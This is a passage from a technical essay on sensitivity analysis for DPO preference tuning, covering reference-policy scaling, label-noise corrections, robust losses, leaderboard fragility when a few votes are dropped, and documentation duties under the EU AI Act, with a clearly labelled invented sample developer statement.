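If the posterior is sensitive only to the likelihood, this suggests that the data dominate. If it is sensitive to both the likelihood and the prior, the two may conflict, and if it is sensitive mainly to the prior, the data probably contain little information about that parameter. In one case study, Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from 13 measurements, using the same apparently harmless prior for each coefficient. The diagnostic flagged only wrist circumference. Wrists vary much less than abdomens, so the wrist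 coefficient has to be larger, and the prior was pulling it towards zero. After they rescaled the priors, the wrist estimate changed from −1.45 to −1.86.

They caution against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear. If the wrist prior had been based on real knowledge, changing it might have been wrong. A lack of warnings is also inconclusive, because power-scaling changes a prior in only one way. It cannot, for example, move the prior's centre without changing its shape.

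For DPO, the reference policy takes the place of the prior. Raising it to the power $\alpha$, as Cho's variant of the loss does, gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = 4\times\left(\frac{1}{9}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ the odds are $4/3$, with $\alpha = 1$ they are $4/9$, and with $\alpha = 2$ they are $4/81$. The other column below applies $\alpha$ to the evidence factor instead, so the odds are $4^{\alpha}/9$. This is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $\alpha$.

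| Power $\alpha$ | A, scaling the reference | A, scaling the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 18% |
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 5% | 64% |

The two columns move in opposite directions, the pattern that Kallioinen and colleagues associate with a conflict between prior and data. That diagnosis is correct here, since the reference favours B by 9 to 1 and the annotators favour A by 4 to 1. A and B are equally likely when $9^{\alpha} = 4$, so their order changes at $\alpha = \log 4/\log 9$, or about 0.63. Raising the reference probabilities to that power and renormalising gives A 20%, which is easier to judge than the power itself. If a second SFT run could plausibly have given A 20%, the order of the two answers depends on chance variation between training runs.

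For the diagnosis to work, the developer had to scale the evidence factor rather than the likelihood of the votes themselves. Counting every vote twice doesn't move DPO's minimum, so the model would have appeared sensitive to the reference but not at all to the data, which normally means that the data are uninformative.

### If some of the votes are wrong

Pericchi remarks that errors in the model of the data usually matter more than errors in the prior. A simple assumption about the votes is that each label records what the annotator really preferred. Suppose instead that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels were flipped at random, through slips or software errors. If the true share for A is $p$, the recorded share is $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. Setting this to 0.8 and solving for the true odds gives

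$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.8-\varepsilon}{0.2-\varepsilon}$$

The corrected target multiplies these odds by the reference odds of 1 to 9.

| Flip rate $\varepsilon$ | True share for A | Corrected target for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 31% |
| 5% | 83% | 36% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 44% |
| 12.5% | 90% | 50% |
| 15% | 93% | 59% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% |

The order changes once the flip rate passes 12.5%, where the true odds are $0.675/0.075$, or 9 to 1. A flip rate above 20% is impossible here, because even unanimous annotators would then have given A less than 80% of the votes. Below 20%, the votes on this pair fit every row equally well, so more votes of the same kind would not help identify the flip rate. The developer would need other evidence, such as a careful second judgement of a sample of pairs.

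A developer could report the two calculations like this:

With $\beta = 1$, our target gives A 31%, so B remains the likelier answer although 80% of annotators prefer A, because the reference policy gives A only 10%. The order reverses if we raise the reference probabilities to a power below 0.63 and renormalize, which is equivalent to using a reference that gives A more than 20%. It also reverses if random errors flipped more than 12.5% of the labels and we correct for them. We have not measured the error rate, or how much the reference varies between SFT runs.

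The last sentence is the most useful because it identifies two measurements that could settle whether the result is fragile. The thresholds alone can't settle this, because a 12.5% error rate might be likely for tired annotators but very unlikely for a rule that checks arithmetic.

### Dropping a few data points

Another test removes data while keeping the assumptions fixed. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) look for the small set of observations whose removal would change a study's conclusion the most. Trying every set is impractical because even with 400 observations, there are over a billion ways to drop four, and testing them all at one second per analysis would take more than 33 years.

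They approximate the search by giving each observation a weight of 1 and calculating how fast the result changes as that weight falls. This rate is the observation's influence, and the sum of the largest influences predicts the effect of dropping those observations together. The analyst then reruns the analysis once without them, so any reversal found this way is certain.

In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one observation out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. Broderick and colleagues show that a small standard error does not rule out this sensitivity. A standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but the change from dropping the most influential 1% of observations doesn't, because 1% of a larger sample is more observations. The sensitivity depends on the size of the estimated effect relative to the noise in individual observations. They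 recommend treating a sensitive result as less likely to hold in a slightly different population, rather than discarding it.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to leaderboards that rank language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to votes. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version in second place had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

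| Ranking | Judge | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The Chatbot Arena result is less alarming because the two versions of GPT-4 had nearly equal scores, so the data barely supported either order. Huang and colleagues find that rankings are more fragile when scores are close. MT-bench was much more stable, perhaps because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators. The check took under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

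Failing to find a fragile set is weaker evidence than finding one. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) shows that influence-based methods can miss real fragility even in a linear regression with one predictor. One outlier can hide the effect of another, so neither looks influential until the other is removed. The only method that passed all the paper's tests was removing one point at a time and recalculating everything after each removal.

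In the two-answer example with 100 votes, the developer would have to drop 12 of B's 20 votes to put A ahead, since 80 to 8 exceeds 9 to 1 but 80 to 9 does not. The result is therefore fairly robust. But where a pair has only one vote, dropping it removes all the direct evidence about that pair, so the test makes more sense for a conclusion that draws on many pairs, such as how often the trained model adds a caveat.

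### Losses with robustness built in

Instead of testing an assumption after training, a developer can use a loss designed to tolerate its failure. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct DPO for labels flipped at random with a known rate $\varepsilon$. Write $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ for the DPO loss on a recorded vote and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ for the loss if the label were reversed. Their loss, rDPO, is

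$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on the true labels. For a simplified class of policies and with good coverage, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ increases the estimation error by a factor of at most about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Keeping the error the same therefore takes at most about 1.6 times as much data at a flip rate of 10%, and 25 times as much at 40%. They report that rDPO was more robust than DPO to added label noise on film reviews and on Anthropic's dialogue data.

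An older heuristic, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the second term instead of subtracting it and drops the denominator. Both losses are meant to handle noisy labels, but they move the model in opposite directions. In the example, with a 10% flip rate, rDPO raises A from 31% to 44% because correcting for the flips implies a larger true majority, while cDPO lowers A to 24% because it treats the recorded majority as overstated.

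The difference is sharper when a pair has a single vote. The cDPO loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap of $\log 9$, or 2.2, so it does not push the gap any wider. The rDPO loss has no minimum. At this flip rate, its push towards the winner never falls below an eighth, whereas DPO's push approaches zero as the gap grows. Only shared parameters and early stopping therefore limit the gap under rDPO. A developer worried about overconfidence in single votes would find cDPO safer, even though rDPO has the better guarantee.

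A third option keeps maximum likelihood and puts the flip rate into the model of the vote. In the example, it gives the same 44% as rDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues also criticise this option because it biases the loss, but a biased loss can still have the right minimum. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) proves that maximum likelihood achieves a nearly optimal error rate in a setting where the flip rate is known because software deliberately flips labels to protect annotators' privacy. In other settings the rate is a guess, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation.

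Weng and colleagues also allow a more severe error than random flips, in which a share $\alpha$ of labels can come from any distribution. This is the contamination formula applied to labels. They prove that the resulting error grows in proportion to $\alpha$, whereas earlier work had only shown growth with $\sqrt{\alpha}$. With 1% of labels corrupted, these terms are 0.01 and 0.1, before constants. The proof still assumes that the uncorrupted labels follow Bradley–Terry and that the data cover the best policy's answers.

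Distributionally robust losses guard against a difference between the training data and the people who will use the model. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise the worst average DPO loss over all data distributions within a distance $\rho$ of the training data:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\,D(P,\,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\big]$$

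Here $P_0$ is the distribution of the training data. One version, KLDPO, measures distance by KL divergence and in practice gives more weight to votes that the model currently predicts badly. The other, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In practice, WDPO adds a penalty on how quickly the loss changes with small changes in the data.

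Other losses let less of the data vary. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) formulates a robust DPO that guards against a change in the mix of prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which holds the prompts and answers fixed and lets only the vote probabilities vary, on the grounds that collecting more data is unlikely to remove uncertainty about human preferences. *TPO* (2026) separates shifts between groups, shifts between prompts and shifts in the votes on each prompt, and argues that no earlier loss covered all three.

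For a single pair, this kind of robustness trains the model for the most even vote split that the set allows. That split is the worst case because votes are hardest to predict when they split evenly. In the example, a KL radius of 0.028 allows shares for A between 70% and 89%, so the robust target uses 70% and gives A 21%. A radius of 0.22 allows an even split, and the votes then no longer move the model from the reference's 10%.

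| Loss | Error it allows for in the example | A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 31% |
| rDPO | 10% of labels flipped | 44% |
| cDPO | 10% of labels flipped | 24% |
| KL-robust DPO | True share between 70% and 89% | 21% |

A developer who asks for a "robust" loss could therefore end up with A at 44% or at 21%. Each loss also replaces the assumption that the data are right with an assumption about how wrong they might be. A radius that is too small gives little protection, while one that is too large stops the annotators' votes from influencing the model. The training votes don't show how much future users will differ from the annotators.

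The guarantees are also weaker than the name suggests. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ votes, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap. The approximation behind WDPO relies on a radius that shrinks as the dataset grows, whereas a real difference between annotators and users doesn't shrink when more annotators vote.

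Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then scored it under preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. DPO did best when the two matched and got worse as they diverged, while both robust losses stayed stable. They also trained Llama models on preferences from a reward model. At 8 billion parameters, one KLDPO setting beat DPO on instruction following (0.72 to 0.62) and mathematics (0.24 to 0.03), but did worse on multistep reasoning (0.34 to 0.44). DPO's mathematics score was lower than the 1-billion-parameter model's 0.08, so the DPO baseline may have been faulty, and part of the gain may reflect damage that DPO did.

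### What sensitivity analysis costs

The calculations for two answers take almost no computing, but the same test on a real model requires retraining. Combining three reference policies with three flip rates takes nine runs, and these need repeating because results vary randomly between runs. Gelman and colleagues regard fitting a series of models as a normal part of statistical work. They accept that limited time and computing power force shortcuts, and recommend treating each one as an approximation to the full analysis.

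The most obvious shortcut is to run the test on a small model, but the evidence suggests that the results may not transfer to larger ones. The best DPO settings in Mahadik and colleagues' experiments did not carry over reliably from one model size to another, and neither did SimPO's rank in Li's comparison. KLDPO, a robust loss, left the mathematics score of Xu and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model at 0.08, the same as DPO, but raised that of the 3-billion-parameter model from 0.08 to 0.19. They used different settings at the two sizes, so size may not be the only cause. Still, a developer who had tested only the smaller model would have missed this improvement.

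Reweighting avoids retraining. By the formula for DPO's target, raising the reference to the power $\alpha$ multiplies each answer's probability under the trained policy by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha-1}$, before normalization. A developer could therefore sample answers from the trained model, weight them by this factor, and estimate what a different reference would have produced. In the example with $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights are $0.1^{-0.5} = 3.16$ for A and $0.9^{-0.5} = 1.05$ for B. These weights turn samples that are 31% A and 69% B into an estimate of 57% for A, which matches the direct calculation.

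For long answers, this method works only for small changes. Suppose the log-probabilities of sampled answers under the reference follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the effective sample size is about 37% of the original. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it is about one ten-millionth, because nearly all the weight falls on a single answer. The method also assumes that training reached DPO's target, which early stopping usually prevents.

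Influence estimates could in principle identify the votes that most affect a trained policy. The approximation that Broderick and colleagues use assumes that the fitted model exactly solves its estimating equations, but a language model whose training stops early doesn't. In the leaderboard tests, refitting took at most a few minutes and gave the same answer every time, so the researchers could confirm each reversal. Retraining a language model without the identified votes requires a full training run, and a small change in its behaviour might come from the random seed. Success on leaderboards is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a policy trained with DPO.

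Each shortcut fails in a different way, so a developer could sensibly use the ones that take little compute to choose which full training runs to do. The algebra shows which assumptions can change the target at all, and reweighting shows the effect of small changes on real text. The developer could then retrain the full model at both ends of the plausible range for the assumption that matters most, and repeat the original run to measure random variation. Two runs at the extremes can miss a reversal in the middle of the range, but they test the model that people will use.

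## What should developers write down, and who could check it?

Economists often fit models that they know are only roughly right, and some of their advice on reporting the results would suit preference tuning. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2026) discusses the choice of estimator, the formula that turns data into an estimate. If the model is right, the standard estimators all approach the same number as data accumulate, and the best one is the most precise. But they approach different numbers if the model is wrong, so choosing an estimator also means choosing what to estimate. Similarly, when no set of scores fits the votes in DPO, the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

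### A precedent in economics

Andrews and colleagues reviewed 36 papers published in the *American Economic Review* between 2020 and 2024 that used the generalized method of moments. This method chooses a model's parameters so that the averages it predicts match those in the data. In 22 of the papers, the models were over-identified, meaning they had more equations than unknowns, so the equations could conflict. The J-statistic measures how much they conflict, but only 3 of the 22 papers reported it. In 14 of the 22, the researchers gave no results using the weights that give the most precise estimates when the model is right, and some chose weights by hand to favour the equations they cared about most.

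Andrews and colleagues don't object to this in principle, since nobody needs the most precise estimator of a wrong model. They make four recommendations:

- Researchers should separate two ways of being wrong. A model can fail to fit the data, or it can fit the data and still misdescribe how they relate to the quantity of interest. For example, votes could fit Bradley–Terry perfectly even if annotators were rewarding length instead of accuracy.
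- They should say what their estimator estimates, and why they prefer it to the most precise one.
- They should use standard errors that remain valid when the model is wrong. The usual formula for this method doesn't, but re-estimating the model on resampled data often does.
- They should report the J-statistic even if they never use it as a test.

The last recommendation rests on a new theorem about how far a researcher can steer a result. Suppose two independent surveys measure the same quantity and give 10 and 14, each with a standard error of 1. The most precise estimate is their average, 12, with a standard error of 0.71. $J$ is the squared gap between the surveys divided by the gap's variance, $16/2 = 8$, so $\sqrt{J}$ is 2.83. A researcher who accepts a variance $1+\tau^2$ times the minimum can report any estimate in the range

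$$\hat\theta \pm \tau\sqrt{J}\,\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the most precise estimate and $\hat\sigma$ its standard error. Accepting 10% more variance allows anything from 11.4 to 12.6. Weights of −1 and 2 give an estimate of 18 with a standard error of 2.24, which differs "significantly" from 12.

In large samples, a researcher who can freely choose the weights can put the estimate at least about $\sqrt{J}$ standard errors away from any value they want to reject. If $\sqrt{J}$ is above 1.96, they can therefore reject any hypothesis at the 5% level. This theorem assumes that the model's error is about as large as the sampling error. Andrews and colleagues obtained J-statistics for six papers, and $\sqrt{J}$ was above 1.96 in three of them, although the usual test rejected only one model at the 5% level.

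The same arithmetic works for votes, though Andrews and colleagues did not study preference losses. In the earlier example with groups P and Q, $y_1$ trails $y_2$ by 0.01 in log-odds when we estimate the gap from direct votes, but leads by 0.22 when we estimate it through $y_3$. With about 900 votes on each pair, $\sqrt{J}$ would be around 1.96. The mix of pairs determines how much weight each estimate gets, which is why changing the mix changed DPO's winner.

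### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation up to date and to give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, which include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the developers designed the model to optimise for, and the relevance of the different parameters. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments left that wording unchanged.

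Read literally, this covers the choice of a preference loss and of $\beta$. But Annex XI doesn't mention either, and it requires only information suited to the model's size and risk. The European Commission's *Annex 4* page has a similar list for high-risk AI systems, which, unlike Annex XI, explicitly includes assumptions about the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used.

Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes a template called the *Model Documentation Form*. The form recommends 400 words on the training process, 200 on how and why the provider made key design choices, and 300 on how it obtained data, including annotation methods. In its worked example, the developers post-train a model on "a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" to align it with human values and make it more useful. That description could apply to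 DPO, IPO or KTO, so a reader couldn't tell from it which objective the developers used.

Few people will read the answers, because companies that build products on a model do not receive the design rationale and the authorities must keep what they receive confidential. The public can therefore learn most about free and open-source models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of those models are exempt from this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk.

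Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

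Voluntary documentation formats existed before the law. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, which are short documents describing a model's intended uses, data, and performance for different groups of people. Thomas Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports in 2022 for systems that learn by reinforcement. In a Reward Report, designers explain what they want the system to optimise and why, and they revise the report as the system changes. This makes Reward Reports the better starting point for documenting a preference loss, although they would need entries for the annotators, the reference policy and the source of the compared responses.

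### What developers disclose

Recent reports on open models give most of the facts needed to work out a loss's target.

| | Olmo 3, reasoning model | LLM-jp-4 | Worked example in the EU form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | DPO, averaged over tokens | DPO, summed over tokens | Not given |
| $\beta$ | 5 | 0.5 | Not given |
| Reference policy | Model at the start of DPO | SFT model | Not given |
| Source of responses | Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B | SFT model | Not given |
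| Annotator | Rule that the larger model wins | Ratings by gpt-oss-120b | "Human preferences" |

Olmo 3's loss averages over tokens, so its $\beta$ can't be compared directly with LLM-jp-4's. It is ten times as large, but for two 200-token responses it is equivalent to 0.025 in the usual formula, which is 20 times looser than LLM-jp-4's setting. This detail is easy to lose track of. The original DPO formula sums over tokens, but *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls the objective "inherently length-normalized" and then reports training with the length-normalised variant.

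"The reference policy" can be ambiguous too. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), the researchers trained models with DPO in two stages, for example for safety and then for helpfulness. The reference for the second stage was the model produced by the first, not the original model. A statement therefore needs to name the exact checkpoint (saved version of the model) used as the reference.

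The reasons for a setting are harder to find than the setting itself. Ettinger and colleagues varied the learning rate and the amount of data for Olmo 3 but kept $\beta$ fixed. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) justifies a $\beta$ of 0.1 as the standard default, and adds that a larger value would constrain the new style too much and a smaller one would risk over-optimisation. This is more explanation than many papers give, but it doesn't cover how far a majority of a given size should move the model.

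Developers of closed models disclose less. OpenAI publishes system cards and a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Such documents generally cover intended behaviour and test results but not the preference loss, its settings or the people who supplied the votes.

### A sample statement

The statement below is invented, including all its numbers. It describes a developer tuning an assistant that answers questions about public services.

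**Run.** Training used DPO with log-probabilities summed over tokens, $\beta = 0.5$, and one pass over 40,000 pairs. One SFT checkpoint supplied the starting weights, the reference policy and both answers in every pair. Sixty paid annotators labeled the pairs, with one vote per pair and extra votes on test pairs.

The goal, set before training, is for 85% to 97% of the model's answers to include a caveat where 80% of annotators prefer an answer with one.

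| Premise or claim | Evidence beforehand | Test and result | What would change the decision | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ suits the goal | Half of the reference's answers have a caveat | DPO's target is 94% | A target outside 85–97% | Report |
| The model meets the goal | A pilot run gave 89% | 91% of 2,000 new answers had a caveat | A share outside 85–97% | Data and trained model |
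| Shared score | Managers expected little disagreement | On 600 pairs, two people agreed 69% of the time and one person voting twice agreed 78%. The premise fails, but every region prefers caveats | A region where most people prefer no caveat | Data with annotator codes |
| Logistic choice | None | Answers with a predicted 80% chance won 78% of 1,500 held-out votes | An error above 5 points on any type of prompt | Data and trained model |
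| Accurate labels | Annotators had a written guide | Supervisors found slips in 24 of 400 votes (6%). The corrected target is 96.5% | A slip rate above 7% | Data, with the supervisors' judgements |
| Coverage | Both answers come from the reference | 48% of pairs compare an answer that has a caveat with one that doesn't | Less than 10% on any topic | Data |
| Fixed reference | This checkpoint passed a safety review | A second SFT run gave 44% caveats, which lowers the target to 93% | A reference share below 26% or above 67% | Retraining |
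| Flexible policy | None | Not tested | A larger model, trained on the same votes, differs by more than 5 points | Retraining |

The developer goes ahead even though one premise fails and another has no test. The entry on labels is the most fragile because, with 24 slips in 400 votes, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 9%, so it may well exceed the 7% limit. A reader can work this out from the report alone, since the entry gives the count and the limit.

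Outsiders can't tell from a report whether the supervisors rechecked only easy pairs; they need the data. To check the entry on the shared score, they also need annotator codes, which published datasets often leave out.

Retraining is expensive, but outsiders can do it when developers release the starting model and preference data. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), outside researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 SFT model on 24,000 pairs from its official preference data, using the length-normalised loss with a $\beta$ of 5. They were studying learning rates, but someone could use the same model and data to test a different $\beta$ or reference model.

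*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports this kind of check on a premise about response sources. Training on pairs written by Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B, the two models used to generate the data for Olmo 3's reasoning model, raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model's average score over seven tests by only 0.17 points. OLMo 2's mixed preference data raised it by 3.18 points, and pairs from four other combinations of models raised it by between 0.15 and 1.32. The result suggests that a large quality gap between two models isn't enough to make their answers useful training data for every student. It doesn't refute Olmo 3's recipe, because the students tested were small models that don't reason at length.

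The AI Office could do some of this work for closed models, for example by counting caveats in new answers, but its evaluation unit is probably too small to retrain many models.

### Secrecy and privacy

Developers may object that their data sources and settings are trade secrets. Much of the sample statement would reveal little, since a competitor could measure how often the model adds a caveat by asking it questions. The source of the responses and the choice of judge are more sensitive. A developer could publish the goal, the tests and the results, and show the rest in confidence to a regulator or a paid auditor. The public would then have to trust the auditor, who may depend on the developer for future work.

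Annotator privacy is harder to reconcile with checking. Someone who casts hundreds of votes on political or medical answers reveals a lot about themselves, even under a code number, and results for a small region could identify individuals. But without the codes, readers couldn't check whether annotators share one score. Developers could publish only agreement rates and let an auditor recompute them from the private votes. They could also flip some labels at random before release and state what fraction they flipped, so that readers can correct for it.

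### Box-ticking and hindsight

People can easily give empty answers on forms. The checklist for the NeurIPS machine learning conference asks whether a paper's main claims match its contributions and scope. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), which uses a $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO on all seven of its datasets, answers yes and adds, "We included the key assumptions and limitations." That may be true, but it gives a reader nothing to test. Economists' experience is also discouraging because many textbooks recommend the test based on the J-statistic, but few papers report even the statistic.

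On a better form, developers would give a number that could turn out wrong and a threshold at which the decision would change. They should also be able to answer "not tested", because developers who have to justify every premise will write something for each one, and readers can't easily tell a real reason from one made up to fill the box.

Even a precise entry can mislead if the developer chose the goal after seeing the result, or trained models until one appeared to meet it. If each of 20 runs had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

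Banning repeated attempts would be impractical because the best DPO settings vary between models and datasets. Mahadik and colleagues set a better precedent by releasing the configurations and evaluation results of all their runs. A developer with such a list could report the range of outcomes as well as the chosen one, much as the J-statistic summarises the range of estimates that different weights allow. For example, they could give the lowest and highest share of caveats among all runs that scored within a point of the best benchmark result. If the shares ranged from 60% to 99%, readers would know that the choice of run largely determined the behaviour. The runs already exist, so the only extra work is sampling answers from each.

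### Registering the statement in advance

Developers could also file the statement, with a date, before training. It would record the goal, the planned tests, the thresholds and the range of settings they intend to search. The EU's form has fields for a date and a version number, but a duty to keep documentation up to date doesn't require developers to write it before training.

Registration needn't expose secrets. A developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the statement, and reveal the statement later. Anyone can then recompute the code to confirm that the statement hasn't changed. A dishonest developer could register ten statements with different goals and reveal only the one that came true, so the registry would have to show how many statements each developer had filed for a run.

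Reused data are a bigger difficulty, because many preference datasets are public and a developer may have trained on the same votes several times before registering anything. Registration would then prevent the developer from changing the goal after the final run, but not from fitting it to earlier runs. Developers could partly address this by running the tests on prompts and votes they collect after registering. Plans also change for good reasons, for instance when a pilot shows that annotators misread the instructions. Dated amendments would let readers see what changed and judge whether the reason is convincing.

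There is no evidence yet on whether any of this would improve preference tuning. Registration seems most promising for the goal and the thresholds. Developers usually find $\beta$, the learning rate and the stopping point by tuning, so for those it makes more sense to register the search range.
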